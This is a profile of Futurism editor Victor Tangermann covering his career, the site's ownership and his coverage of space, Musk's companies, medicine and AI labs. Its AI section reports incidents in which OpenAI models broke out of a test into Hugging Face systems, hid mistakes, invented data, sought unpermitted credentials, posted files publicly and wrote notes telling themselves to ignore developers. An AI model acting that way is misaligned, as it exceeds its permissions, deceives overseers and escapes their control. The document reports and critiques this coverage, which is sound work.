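# Victor Tangermann: career and work at Futurism

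## Career: from AskMen and a photography studio to senior editor

Victor Tangermann is a journalist and senior editor at Futurism, a science and technology news site based in New York City. He has worked there since 2017 and both edits and writes, on subjects from spaceflight to generative AI. Futurism's *About Us* describes the site as mostly news, with some features, interviews and occasional opinion pieces, about science and technology on a scale that moves markets or changes societies. Its remit excludes reviews of consumer gadgets.

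Most public information about Tangermann's career comes from Futurism's author page, written in Tangermann's own words, a short biographical note under the articles, and the masthead, which lists staff and their titles. Outside sources help date some of the articles and the company's changes of owner, but add almost nothing about Tangermann's jobs.

### Before Futurism

In the October 2025 version of the author page, Tangermann lists McGill University, in Montreal, under education and mentions having worked at AskMen, a men's lifestyle website, and "a small photography studio". Tangermann gives no degree, subject or year for McGill, no name for the studio, and no title or dates for either job. The order of the two jobs is also uncertain, because Tangermann mentions both in a single sentence that may not be chronological.

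The studio may have led to Tangermann's work at Futurism, since design is the first kind of work Tangermann mentions there. But Tangermann does not make that connection, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing what the work at the studio or AskMen involved.

### Design, writing and editing

The author page lists 2017 as the year Tangermann started at Futurism but gives no month or first job title. Tangermann writes that the role "has evolved to encompass design, writing, and increasingly editing". The word "encompass" suggests that new kinds of work were added to the old, and the dated articles fit that reading better than one in which each kind replaced the last.

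One of Tangermann's early articles, *A Timeline for Humanity's Colonization of Space*, sets out at length the plans of NASA, SpaceX, Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin from late 2017 into the 2030s. Its date, 30 October 2017, comes from *Victor Tangermann*, a page on the unconnected membership site Live Forever Club that lists a handful of Tangermann's articles. The text supports this date, because Tangermann describes the first launch of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket as still to come in 2017 and treats 2018 as the year ahead.

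So Tangermann was writing at length for the site within the first year. If there was a period of design work alone, it lasted ten months at most, and perhaps much less, because the Live Forever Club list is partial and older bylines may exist. (A byline is the line that names an article's author.)

Tangermann's design work is harder to see. The space timeline credits its images to SpaceX, Virgin Galactic, Blue Origin, NASA and the Planetary Society, and none to him. Futurism's author page for Tag Hartman-Simkins, its director of design, gives some idea of what design at the site can involve. Hartman-Simkins makes original illustrations and graphics, designed the site's layout and occasionally writes for it. Tangermann is not the only person at Futurism to have worked on both visuals and writing, but the page does not show which of those design tasks, if any, he did in 2017.

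Tangermann kept writing while working as an editor. Live Forever Club has further articles by Tangermann from July and September 2019, May 2020 and October 2025, and two of the five stories on Futurism's most-popular list in June 2026 were by Tangermann.

### The company and its owners

Tangermann joined Futurism in 2017, the year the site gives as its own beginning. Its About page traces its start to a grant that year from the Knight Foundation, an American foundation that funds journalism. However, a press release by Hebert (2021), *Recurrent Ventures Acquires Futurism from Singularity University*, says the site was "founded in 2014" and grew from a single science page on Reddit. *Recurrent buys Futurism* (2021), in the trade publication Press Gazette, also gives 2014, but it cites the press release and so isn't independent evidence for that date.

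The site was already running before 2017. Jaquith's *A Brief History of Technology* (2016), an infographic on Futurism, is dated 29 December 2016. Most likely, 2014 refers to the Reddit page, and 2017 to the grant and the launch of the company in its present form. Futurism's own account is consistent with this, since the sentence that mentions the grant also says the site grew out of "an infographic on a subreddit" (one of Reddit's topic forums). However, none of these sources explains the two dates together, and the case for 2014 still rests on the press release. In either case, Tangermann joined a site that already had articles and writers.

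Tangermann first worked at Futurism under its founders, Alex Klokus and Jordan Lejuwaan. In 2019 Singularity University, despite its name a technology business backed by Google and Deloitte, took over Futurism. According to Hebert, Futurism remained an independent media organisation under its new owner.

Money was tight at Futurism during the pandemic. In *Dear Futurism Readers*, an undated letter, James Del, who then ran the business side as publisher, described a "small, ten-person operation" that could not support itself on advertising alone. Futurism had closed its Brooklyn office and begun to charge for access, at $5.99 a month or $59.99 a year. Del did not name the ten people, so the letter is not direct evidence about Tangermann, but it shows how small the company was when, according to the author page, Tangermann's role was widening. The current About page lists advertising and sales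 commissions as the site's sources of income and does not mention subscriptions.

Singularity University owned the site for about two years. Del told The Daily Beast in July 2021 that Futurism had started to look for a new owner when Singularity University's "business model changed". The buyer was Recurrent Ventures, a venture-funded company that had bought 18 media brands over the previous several years, including *Popular Science*, *Saveur* and *Field & Stream*. Recurrent announced the purchase on 26 July 2021 and did not disclose the price. Jon Christian, then Futurism's managing editor, told The Daily Beast that with the new backing the staff were "going to loosen the collar, be a little less risk-averse" about the site's voice, audiences and editorial range.

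Recurrent has since sold four brands to Ziff Davis, another digital media group, according to a company notice of 1 May 2026, *Ziff Davis Acquires Business of Home, Domino, Dwell, and Popular Science* (Debenedetti, 2026). The sale did not include Futurism, but it did include *Popular Science*, which Recurrent's chief executive, Lance Johnson, had presented in 2021 as a natural companion for Futurism. In June 2026, Futurism's pages still carried a 2026 Recurrent copyright line, so Recurrent still owned the site then.

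Tangermann's bylines appear in every period of Futurism's ownership. The 2017 timeline dates from the founders' ownership, the articles from summer 2019 and May 2020 from Singularity University's, and those from October 2025 and June 2026 from Recurrent's. Futurism promises in its *Editorial Standards* that owners and investors have no authority over what the site publishes. This is the company's own account, and Tangermann's biographical notes don't mention how the sales affected the work.

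### The senior editor's place on the masthead

The masthead lists seven editorial staff. Foster Kamer, the content director, is first, followed by Jon Christian, the executive editor, and Tangermann, the only senior editor. Below them are two staff writers, Noor Al-Sibai and Maggie Harrison, and two contributors, Frank Landymore and Sharon Adarlo. Design, audience development and publishing have separate entries. The masthead gives only names and titles, so it doesn't show who reports to whom.

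The staff list has no date either. It must date from the summer of 2021 or later, since Futurism appears there as a Recurrent company. Christian has also moved up from managing editor to executive editor, and Del has become "publisher emeritus". But parts of the page around the list look old. The page divides the site into three sections: the latest stories, a column of short news items named The Byte, and a medical section named Neoscope. Hebert described much the same arrangement in the 2021 press release. By June 2026 the site's menus had neither The Byte nor Neoscope, and sorted articles under headings such as Artificial Intelligence, Space and Advanced Transport. The staff list could well be as old as the description of the three sections. Tangermann and Landymore were still publishing in June 2026, but the masthead alone is weak evidence that everybody else on it was still there.

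No available source dates Tangermann's promotion to senior editor. A first-person note beneath the 2017 space timeline begins "I'm a senior editor at Futurism", but it comes from the March 2026 version of the page, and Futurism surrounds old articles with new material. In June 2026, for example, the most-popular list under Jaquith's 2016 infographic included a story about Anthropic calling for a global freeze on AI advances. The note is therefore good evidence that Tangermann was a senior editor in March 2026, but it is no evidence about October 2017. The masthead shows that Tangermann also held the title at some point after Recurrent's purchase, though the promotion could have come before or after the purchase.

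The fullest description of the post is Tangermann's own, in a brief note under the timeline. Tangermann says the work includes both editing and writing, and lists NASA and the private space industry first among the subjects, followed by artificial intelligence, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and technology and medical policy. Tangermann does not mention assigning stories, managing writers or deciding what the site covers.

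Some of that work belongs to Christian. On a similar author page, Christian claims responsibility for "editing, assigning, and scouting", and describes days often spent on reporting and commentary that appears under colleagues' bylines. Both describe editing as part of their job, but only Christian mentions assigning. How they divide the editing is not public. They might split it by subject, by the length of the piece or by who is on shift, but this can't be determined from their titles alone.

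Futurism's editorial standards require every piece to go through at least one edit or be published through a "designated editor", who is responsible for its facts, sourcing and quality. A senior editor would be an obvious person to hold that responsibility, but the standards don't list the designated editors. An edited story normally appears under its writer's name, as Christian's description of the job suggests, so outside readers can count the articles Tangermann has written but have no comparable way to count the ones Tangermann has edited. The author page is the only evidence that editing takes up a growing share of the job.

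## Subjects covered: space, transport, Elon Musk's companies and science

On the author page, Tangermann describes a lasting fascination with space exploration and advanced transportation, and with the policy and regulation that help determine whether projects in those fields succeed. Tangermann also lists clean energy, physics, biology, "the vagaries of tech leadership" and the effects of generative AI on society and democratic institutions.

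Thirteen articles from July 2019 to November 2026, excluding those on OpenAI and Anthropic, allow a rough check of that list. Seven are about Elon Musk or his companies, four about medical research and two about other space subjects. Coverage of two of the listed interests is almost entirely about Musk, since all three transport articles concern Tesla and all three about a technology leader concern Musk. None is about clean energy or physics, but that is weak evidence that Tangermann neglects them, because thirteen articles must be a small part of nine years' work and include nothing from 2018, 2021, 2023 or 2024.

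### NASA's failed telescope rescue

Tangermann's interest in space policy is clearest in *NASA Set Up a Major Test of Its New Strategy Under Trump* (26 August 2026). The article covers an attempt to save the Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory, a NASA telescope launched in 2004 to track gamma-ray bursts and exploding stars. Solar storms had made Swift sink faster than expected. It had no propulsion of its own, as Axios noted in *NASA aborts attempt to save dying space telescope* (2026), so something else had to push it back up.

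NASA hired a startup, Katalyst Space Technologies, to send a robotic spacecraft named LINK to meet the Swift telescope in orbit, take hold of it and push it into a higher, more stable orbit. The price was $30 million, according to PBS's *Rescue mission launches to save NASA telescope that's falling back to Earth*. NASA had paused Swift's observations to preserve its orbit for as long as possible, and hoped to have the telescope working again by September.

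Tangermann begins the story in 2022, when billionaire entrepreneur Jared Isaacman offered to pay for a similar mission to the Hubble Space Telescope. A modified SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule would have docked with Hubble and raised its orbit. NASA turned the idea down in 2024, saying the risks outweighed the scientific return. Isaacman has since become head of NASA, with what Tangermann describes as a massive push from Musk. Tangermann presents the Swift mission as Isaacman's chance to try the old plan on a different telescope.

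LINK launched in early July and had weeks of trouble with attitude control, the system that keeps a spacecraft pointed in the right direction. NASA abandoned the rescue on 19 August and blamed that fault, Smithsonian magazine reported in *NASA-Funded Mission to Rescue a Falling Space Telescope Officially Ends in Failure*. Kovac wrote in *NASA's rescue mission for the falling Swift space telescope has failed* that Swift will probably burn up in the atmosphere before the end of the year. On 23 September, Smith (2026) reported in *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* that LINK was also falling and would re-enter within about a day.

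For Tangermann, the failure matters beyond the loss of one telescope. The article's summary describes the mission as a major test of NASA's strategy of leaning on startups for critical services, and says the outcome "could have broad implications". The headline is worded more strongly, saying that the "unfortunate result" "will have long-ranging repercussions". A quotation just below the headline defends the mission as worth attempting anyway.

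The more cautious wording is easier to defend because one failed spacecraft is weak evidence about startups in general. Katalyst was also rushing to save a telescope that NASA would otherwise have lost, and an established contractor might have failed on the same schedule.

The mission is also less closely connected to Isaacman than Tangermann suggests. Tangermann places the news of Katalyst's contract in June 2026, just over six months after Isaacman took office. But Smith dates the start of the joint effort to about September 2025, roughly three months before Isaacman arrived. Isaacman may have eagerly supported the mission because it closely resembled the Hubble plan, but he seems to have inherited it.

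### The interviews

Tangermann mentions "interviewing luminaries" in space and transport but doesn't name any of them, and no published interview that fits the description has been found.

In a public tweet on 19 February 2022, the former astronaut Chris Hadfield recommended Kepler-442b, a planet 1,200 light years away, as a target for the James Webb Space Telescope. Mind Matters' *Former Astronaut Names Planet He Thinks Most Likely To Have Life* reports the recommendation and cites Tangermann's 2022 article on the search for habitable planets, which describes researchers' efforts to narrow down the list of planets worth observing. This connection doesn't show that Tangermann interviewed Hadfield, because anyone could quote the tweet without speaking to him. In the Swift article, Tangermann takes one of Isaacman's remarks from a tweet.

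The interviews may well exist, perhaps as a few quotations inside news stories. For now, the author page is the only evidence of them.

### Musk and Twitter in 2022

The earliest of the seven Musk articles is Tangermann's *Friend of Elon Musk Says He's Surrounded by Sycophants and Yes Men*. An academic article, Ranger and Ranger's *Muskian Futurism* (2025), dates it 11 August 2022, but Tangermann describes the layoffs that followed Musk's takeover of Twitter, which was not completed until late October. A Fortune article of 8 November 2022, Mellor's *Early Twitter investor and Musk pal warns the billionaire is surrounded*, reports the same warning from the same friend. Ranger and Ranger probably misread 11/8, the American form of 8 November, as 11 August.

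The friend is Chris Sacca, an early investor in Twitter, and most of the article recounts a thread he posted there. Sacca argued that no one around Musk would challenge him anymore, because agreeing with him was easier and brought more money and status. He thought this was especially dangerous at Twitter because the company's main problems, unlike those of batteries and rockets, had no clear-cut solutions.

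Tangermann pairs the thread with a story from Steve Krenzel, a former Twitter engineer. Krenzel was pressured to build something unethical for an advertiser and complained directly to Jack Dorsey, then the chief executive, who made sure the project didn't go ahead. The comparison is useful because Krenzel objected and Dorsey listened, which Sacca thought was missing with Musk.

Tangermann opens the article by calling the takeover "a near-total disaster" so far, and later writes that Musk has a long history of quashing dissent. But the article also includes Sacca's admiration for Musk's thinking and ambition, and Tangermann leaves open whether Musk could still turn Twitter around.

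### Tesla, SpaceX and xAI in 2026

The other six Musk articles date from September to November 2026. On 8 September, Tangermann wrote about Alex Gibney's forthcoming film *Musk* in *Elon Musk Seems Legitimately Shaken Over This New Documentary* (2026). Two articles on the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, followed within a week. *There's a Huge Economic Problem With Tesla's Cybercabs* (2026) casts doubt on the economics of Tesla's plan for entrepreneurs to buy and run fleets of the taxis as a business. *Tesla Investors Disturbed by Cybercab's Obvious Lack of Progress* (2026) is about investors' worry that Tesla was no closer to the vehicle's fundamental goals. In November, the morning after the midterm elections, Tangermann wrote in *Elon Musk in Real Trouble After Humiliating Defeat* (2026) that Musk's decision to go "all-in on Texas" could backfire after the Democrats' landslide.

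In his longer arguments about Musk's companies, Tangermann tends to credit the engineering and then attack the business. *SpaceX Investors Are Losing Their Minds Trying to Figure Out Why* (29 September 2026) opens with the 14th test flight of Starship, SpaceX's giant rocket, which Tangermann describes as an overwhelming success by most accounts. An engine failed, and the flight fell well short of the six orbits SpaceX had planned. But Starship reached a stable orbit about 171 miles up, released 26 Starlink satellites and splashed down gently in the Pacific.

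SpaceX's shares nevertheless fell by just over 2% that day. Tangermann quotes puzzled investors on X and notes that other accounts there suggested the market had already priced in a success. He himself attributes the fall to SpaceX's finances. The company was losing billions of dollars a year, and he considers its valuation of just under $2 trillion "massively overinflated".

Tangermann also writes that the recent merger with xAI, Musk's AI company, had deepened SpaceX's losses. None of the thirteen articles is about xAI, so they offer little basis for comparing Tangermann's coverage of it with that of Tesla or SpaceX.

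Tangermann takes a similar approach in *Tesla's New Flying Death Trap Looks a Lot Like a Cybertruck* (16 October 2026). He grants that Tesla has "finally made good" on an old promise that its new Roadster would fly. At a demonstration the night before, the car leapt over a row of other Tesla models using cold-gas thrusters, which push by releasing compressed gas. It also clung to a vertical ramp using fans that press it against the surface with up to twice the force of gravity.

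Tangermann then compares the Roadster's looks with those of the Cybertruck, Tesla's angular pickup, and brings up the Cybertruck's record of rusting panels, poor glue, excess weight and faulty steering. Tangermann admits that nobody knows yet whether the Roadster will have the same faults. The case for "death trap" therefore depends mainly on the argument that if the thrusters can throw a car high into the air, any malfunction could put the driver in severe danger. That is a reasonable worry about a flying car, but Tangermann cites no crash or safety test of the Roadster, and the headline claims much more than the argument supports.

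Tangermann's use of share prices is weaker still. Tangermann reads both a fall of about 2%, in the SpaceX article, and a rise of less than 2%, in the Roadster article, as signs that investors were unimpressed. Either reading might be right, since investors may have expected more, but together they suggest that Tangermann had settled on the story before looking at the price. Musk had also told the audience that the Roadster would not matter much to Tesla's finances, which would explain the small rise without any disappointment.

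Tangermann's tone toward Musk was already hostile in November 2022, so there is no clear sign of a turn against him over the years. The complaints have broadened, though. The 2022 article is about how Musk ran one company, while those from 2026 also cover products, valuations and electoral politics. But a single article from 2022 is a poor baseline, and the 2017 space timeline is too different in kind to serve as an earlier one.

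### Medical research

The medical articles are about early-stage research, and their titles and summaries on Live Forever Club show that some of the promised uses go far beyond the results. In July 2019 Tangermann wrote about a human trial of the gene-editing tool CRISPR for only one of at least 13 types of inherited blindness. The title of an article from that September suggests that heart transplants could become as easy as changing a watch battery, but the summary is about a miniature heart for testing drugs.

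The article of 14 May 2020 concerns a brain implant that let blind people "see" the shapes of letters. Baylor College of Medicine's *New approach allows blind, sighted to "see" shapes* explains that researchers implanted electrodes on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. They stimulated the electrodes in sequence so that the current traced a shape across the cortex, which participants could then perceive.

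On Live Forever Club, the summary of Tangermann's article describes an implant that sends signals from a camera straight to the brain. Baylor describes such a device as a goal that researchers have pursued for decades, and the study as one step towards it. The club may have written the summary itself, so Tangermann may not be responsible for the difference.

The October 2025 article is about tiny particles that restored memory and normal behaviour in mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease. Its title, unlike the heart article's, is cautious and describes particles that "may one day" help restore lost memory. That caution is appropriate because a treatment that works in mice may not work in people.

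Four of the five Tangermann articles that Live Forever Club lists are about medicine. The list probably overstates medicine's share of his work, since the club, judging by its name, is interested in longevity and has a reason to favor medical articles.

### Output and the mix of subjects

Futurism published at least four articles by Tangermann in September 2026, on the 8th, 10th, 15th and 29th. All four are about Musk or his companies. The count leaves out anything Tangermann wrote that month on other subjects, so the real number could be much higher. It may also be missing articles from the two weeks between the last two dates.

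No reliable total is available for Tangermann's articles at Futurism. Multiplying four articles a month by nine years would not give a sound estimate, because four is a minimum count from a single month and Tangermann's job changed over those years.

The articles are short and often published quickly. Futurism estimates a reading time of three minutes for each of the seven from August to November 2026. The Starship, Roadster and midterm articles appeared the morning after the events they cover, but the Swift article came a week after NASA gave up. A senior editor could write several articles of that length in a week and still have time to edit, but four dated articles are too few to tell how often Tangermann does.

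There is also not enough evidence to tell whether AI takes up a growing share of Tangermann's work. Live Forever Club's list runs from 2017 to 2025 and has no articles on AI, but it is too short and selective to reveal a trend. Measuring one would require counting all of Tangermann's bylines by year and subject.

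## Articles on AI companies: how they are built and how others use the work

It is hard to tell how much Tangermann writes about AI, but the articles link to their sources, so it is easier to see how they are built. Three articles from autumn 2026 cover frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. All three are secondary reporting, meaning Tangermann adds context and comment to another outlet's report, a company's post or a public interview, rather than doing original reporting from interviews, documents or observations Tangermann obtained.

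The three headlines are harsher than the articles under them, but Tangermann may not have written the headlines. Editors write them at many publications, and Futurism does not say who wrote these.

### A resignation from Anthropic

*Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (Tangermann, 9 September 2026) is about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just announced that he was leaving Anthropic. The article draws on a Wall Street Journal report and on Coxon's posts on X. Coxon claimed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He told the Journal that by the end of next year "things could be out of control already". In his posts he warned of superhuman systems that could hack anything, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

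Tangermann introduces Coxon in the fourth paragraph, after describing AI researchers "watching in terror" and recalling an incident from earlier in the year, when OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. This background helps a general reader understand why someone inside the industry might worry about losing control, and it is accurate. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, give much the same account of the breach and add that OpenAI called it the most severe event of its kind so far.

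But Tangermann writes that the possibility of rogue AI "has clearly rattled AI researchers to the core", which is a lot to conclude from one resignation. About seven hours earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Agreement from a senior safety researcher who had not resigned is better evidence than a general statement about terror, though two people still don't represent a profession.

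The headline continues with a "terrified researcher" quitting, "Saying the Company Is Threatening the Survival of Humankind". This is narrower than Coxon's accusation in the article, where he faults both OpenAI and Anthropic, and his starkest warning is about "the people building AI" in general. Singling out Anthropic is partly justified, because Coxon had moved there from OpenAI expecting it to be more careful. The first half of the headline conveys that fairly, but the second half would have been closer to his words if it had blamed AI companies generally.

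Sources also differ on how long Coxon had been at Anthropic. Tangermann writes that Coxon moved there from OpenAI earlier in 2026, while the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to three years at the lab. Tangermann is probably closer, because Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested (become his to keep), and at most startups the first portion vests after a year. The three years may cover his time at both companies.

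### OpenAI's six incidents

A week later, on 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act against what developers or users intend. The post also contained six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". Tangermann (2026) covered it the next day, using a different kind of source, a company's report on itself. His headline, *Fearing No Repercussions, OpenAI Admits That Its Rogue AI Agents Performed…*, ends with "a Bunch of Other Terrifying Actions".

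OpenAI's post leads with the procedure, while Tangermann leads with the Hugging Face breach and then covers the new incidents. A line under his headline reads "OpenAI is making up its own rules."

OpenAI largely agrees. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Axios that "There's currently no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards", so the company was acting voluntarily. Under the procedure Fried and Sabin describe, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can go to senior leadership.

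All of those steps take place inside OpenAI, which supports Tangermann's suspicion. But outsiders can hold the company to its published deadlines, and Chen hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulation.

The incidents vary in seriousness. According to Fried and Sabin, models hid mistakes, invented data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and put files on public websites without asking. An unreleased model also wrote itself notes that included directions to ignore its developers. "Terrifying" might suit some of these incidents, but it is too strong a word to cover all six, and OpenAI said it would disclose incidents even when it was unsure how much they mattered. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) uses OpenAI's own word, "concerning".

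Tangermann's summary of two incidents is oddly milder than the one in Axios. Tangermann writes that one agent went online without permission to get a citation and that another shared files with fellow agents. In Axios, Fried and Sabin report that the models in both cases put files on public hosting services, which seems more worrying. Tangermann leaves out this detail, though it would help to justify the article's frightening headline.

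The summary also repeats OpenAI's statement that it had observed the behaviour in the last six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before the post. OpenAI may have been counting from when it noticed each case, but Tangermann's readers would probably assume that all six cases happened within those six months.

"Fearing No Repercussions" makes a claim about OpenAI's motive. In the article, Tangermann is more careful, writing that OpenAI is "seemingly calling the US government's bluff" and expects little retaliation. The evidence is circumstantial. President Trump had mocked the idea of a slowdown, and House speaker Mike Johnson had just said AI companies could regulate themselves. A company that expected no punishment might well disclose more freely, but one that wanted regulation or wanted to get ahead of leaks could publish the same post. The disclosure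 therefore doesn't establish OpenAI's motive.

Tangermann's claim that the new details make OpenAI look even more careless than before is better supported. Chen blamed the incidents partly on models improving faster than the company expected and partly on things OpenAI could "change and improve" internally. Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many such incidents.

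### Sam Altman and the memory shortage

The gap between source and headline is widest in Tangermann's (2026) article of 30 October, *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI…*, about an interview that OpenAI's chief executive gave to the podcast Cheeky Pint. Later in the headline, Altman "Argues They Shouldn't Own Computers".

Altman's quoted remarks are about DRAM, a type of working memory that home computers and AI data centres both need and that the AI boom has made scarce and expensive. Some people want "local inference", running an AI model on their own machine instead of in a data centre. Altman said they assume that open-source models will let them do without data centres. He called it "quite terrible" for everybody to have "a bunch" of the world's DRAM in their own computer, which he thought was a poor way to share out a limited supply. In a shortage, he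 said, "You want maximum utilization in the cloud".

Tangermann ends the "quite terrible" quotation at the word "computer". A fuller version, in GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy…"*, continues "and be used 5% of the time", which gives Altman's reasoning. Memory in a home computer sits idle for most of the day, while a data centre can keep its memory busy by sharing it among many users. On Altman's figure, a chip in constant use could do up to 20 times as much work as the same chip at home. The remark about "maximum utilization" conveys some of this reasoning, but without the 5% figure Altman seems to object to people having the memory at all.

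In the quotations, Altman does not say that people shouldn't own computers. He also did not call for every DRAM chip to go to data centres, which would in effect be an argument against home computers, since they need DRAM too.

Tangermann's paraphrase also goes beyond what Altman said. It has Altman arguing that "selfish individuals" caused the shortage by running models at home when they should have left the chips for large cloud companies "to hoard". In the quotations, Altman says that using memory at home wastes a scarce supply, but he doesn't blame home use for the shortage or call anyone selfish. Tangermann is presumably being sarcastic, but readers who haven't heard the podcast can't easily tell his sarcasm from Altman's argument.

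Other outlets were also critical. Moon (2026), in *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM*, mocked Altman on Engadget, and TechRadar's *He can pry it from my cold, dead hands* took its title from an annoyed consumer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM* stayed closest to the quotation and mentioned the better use of memory in data centres. These three headlines were about memory, and only Futurism's changed the subject to owning a computer. Engadget's page data also include the name of the person who approved the headline, Moon, while Futurism's include only the name of the article's writer.

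Altman later backed away from the remark. In a social media post quoted by GamesRadar+, he wrote "I actually do want the world to have tons of memory". In November he told the news outlet Semafor that everybody should be able to buy plenty of RAM and that "home tinkering is great". He complained that people had misinterpreted him, but maintained that there was "a true part" to the original comment, and conceded that efficient use might not be the right basis for the decision. It would be unfair to fault Tangermann for leaving out the November remarks, but the headline was too strong even for what Altman had said in October.

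Tangermann himself calls the argument "tone-deaf" at a time when computer parts have become so expensive, and he points out that OpenAI is one of the companies that would run the cloud. Both are good reasons to distrust the speaker, but neither answers the argument that shared memory does more work than idle memory. The article opens with a fall of almost 30% in the shares of the chipmaker Intel, which analysts linked to a slowdown in PC sales. This is a better use of a share price than in the Tesla and SpaceX articles, because a fall that large calls for an explanation and Tangermann cites one.

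### Distrust of self-regulation

Much of the alarm in these articles comes from the people Tangermann quotes. Coxon predicts that AI could be out of control within about a year and claims that AI developers fear it could kill everyone. Tangermann's own opinions, which appear around the quotations, are mostly about the companies and the government.

In the OpenAI and Altman articles, Tangermann objects to companies making decisions for everybody else without having to answer for them. The objection is clearest in the OpenAI article, where Tangermann writes that Johnson "said the quiet part out loud" when he suggested that AI companies can regulate themselves. The phrase implies that politicians had already settled on self-regulation and would rather not admit it. Tangermann also notes that a human hacker could have faced real consequences for doing what the models did, which suggests that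 OpenAI is getting off lightly. In the Altman article, Tangermann complains that a few companies are taking scarce chips and expect the public to accept the consequences.

Tangermann seems to find warnings about AI believable and the companies untrustworthy. Some other critics of the industry treat the danger itself as hype. Ranger and Ranger, for example, argue that when Musk warns of an AI catastrophe he is also advertising the power of his products. Tangermann's position is consistent, but it makes it hard for a company to do anything right. Tangermann acknowledges that frontier labs are asking for more government oversight, and calls the result a "bizarre standoff". When OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its failures, Tangermann took it as a sign that the company had nothing to fear. If every disclosure gets that reception, companies have less reason to make the next one. Tangermann's articles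 lean heavily towards the opposite worry, that praise for voluntary reports would let companies decide what the public learns.

Tangermann had covered this criticism of OpenAI before 2026. By about late October 2025, Futurism had listed his article *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*, in which Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, argued that OpenAI was doing too little for users with severe mental health problems. Like the Coxon article, it reports criticism from a former employee.

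Four critical articles are a small sample of nine years' work at the site. Tangermann may also have written favourably about an AI company or published original reporting on one, and either would change this assessment. In articles on Tesla and SpaceX, Tangermann has praised the engineering while attacking the business around it. The three AI articles from autumn 2026 offered less opportunity for that, since none is about a new product.

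### The value of secondary reporting

The strongest argument for this kind of journalism is that readers can check it. The three articles link to the Journal's report, Coxon's posts, OpenAI's post and a video of the podcast, so readers can compare the headline about Altman with what he said. The articles take only three or four minutes to read, by Futurism's estimate, and give people without a Journal subscription the main points of its report. Futurism promises a "gimlet-eyed perspective", meaning a sharp and sceptical one, and Tangermann's comments fit that aim.

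Tangermann's context can also be useful. Fried and Sabin explain OpenAI's procedure far better than he does, but they say little about the politics. He reports the disclosure alongside Trump's and Johnson's remarks, so readers learn why a voluntary procedure might be the only one for some time.

The main drawback of secondary reporting is that it rarely produces new facts. On the day Tangermann's article on Coxon appeared, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published an interview in which Coxon said he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left before any of his equity vested. The interview thus produced a direct response to the suspicion that talk of catastrophe is a form of advertising.

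Headlines also reach people who don't follow the links. *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab*, in the AI news digest AInauten, reproduced Futurism's whole headline, and its short summary was mostly the quotation Futurism had printed underneath. Someone who read only that summary would learn that Coxon had accused Anthropic, but not that he had also accused OpenAI.

Futurism could cover the same subjects without writing headlines this way. When another safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, left Anthropic with a letter warning of a world "in peril", the site ran Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. That headline is still inviting, and it contains nothing that the letter doesn't support.

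### Citations, corrections and criticism

On the author page, Tangermann says that Ars Technica, Gizmodo, PC Magazine, Jalopnik, Fox News and the New York Post have cited the work. The list is plausible, since news sites often link to each other's short articles. But Tangermann gives no titles, dates or links, so it is unclear whether those outlets used a fact Tangermann had found, a quotation from someone else or an opinion, which makes it hard to judge Tangermann's standing from the list.

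Such lists seem to be standard on Futurism's author pages. Frank Landymore's has one in almost the same words, naming CBS News, the Los Angeles Times and the Verge among others. Landymore also claims there to have broken the news that the technology site CNET was using AI to write articles, many of them with factual errors and plagiarism. That story adds to Futurism's reputation for original reporting but isn't evidence about Tangermann's. Tangermann's page doesn't single out any story or mention any awards.

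Two citations can be traced to particular articles by Tangermann. The Mind Matters piece drew on his 2022 article about habitable planets. In *Muskian Futurism*, published in the academic journal tripleC in September 2025, Ranger and Ranger write that people who share Musk's outlook have an interest in siding with him, "even to the point of humiliating sycophancy", and a footnote cites Tangermann's 2022 article on Chris Sacca's warning about yes-men.

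The footnote misspells the name as "Tangemann", so a search for the correct spelling could miss it. The article is also a fairly loose fit for the claim, because Sacca was describing the people around Musk during the Twitter takeover, while Ranger and Ranger are writing about a wider political following in 2025. They use the article as an illustration, and the opinion they rely on is Sacca's, not Tangermann's.

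Futurism does not appear to have corrected any of the three articles from autumn 2026, because each article's metadata lists the same time for publication and last change.

An unsigned comment in AInauten directly criticizes Tangermann's Coxon article. It welcomes the public airing of criticism from inside an AI lab, but complains that the article "leans heavily on fear language" and rests its central claim on a single quotation without technical evidence. The comment is a brief note in a news digest and carries little authority, but its point about the language is fair, since the article's opening sentence describes researchers watching in terror. The complaint about evidence is weaker, because Tangermann quotes several of Coxon's statements, which are good evidence of why he resigned. They are much weaker evidence that AI will soon be out of control, and the article offers little support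 for that claim beyond the Hugging Face breach.
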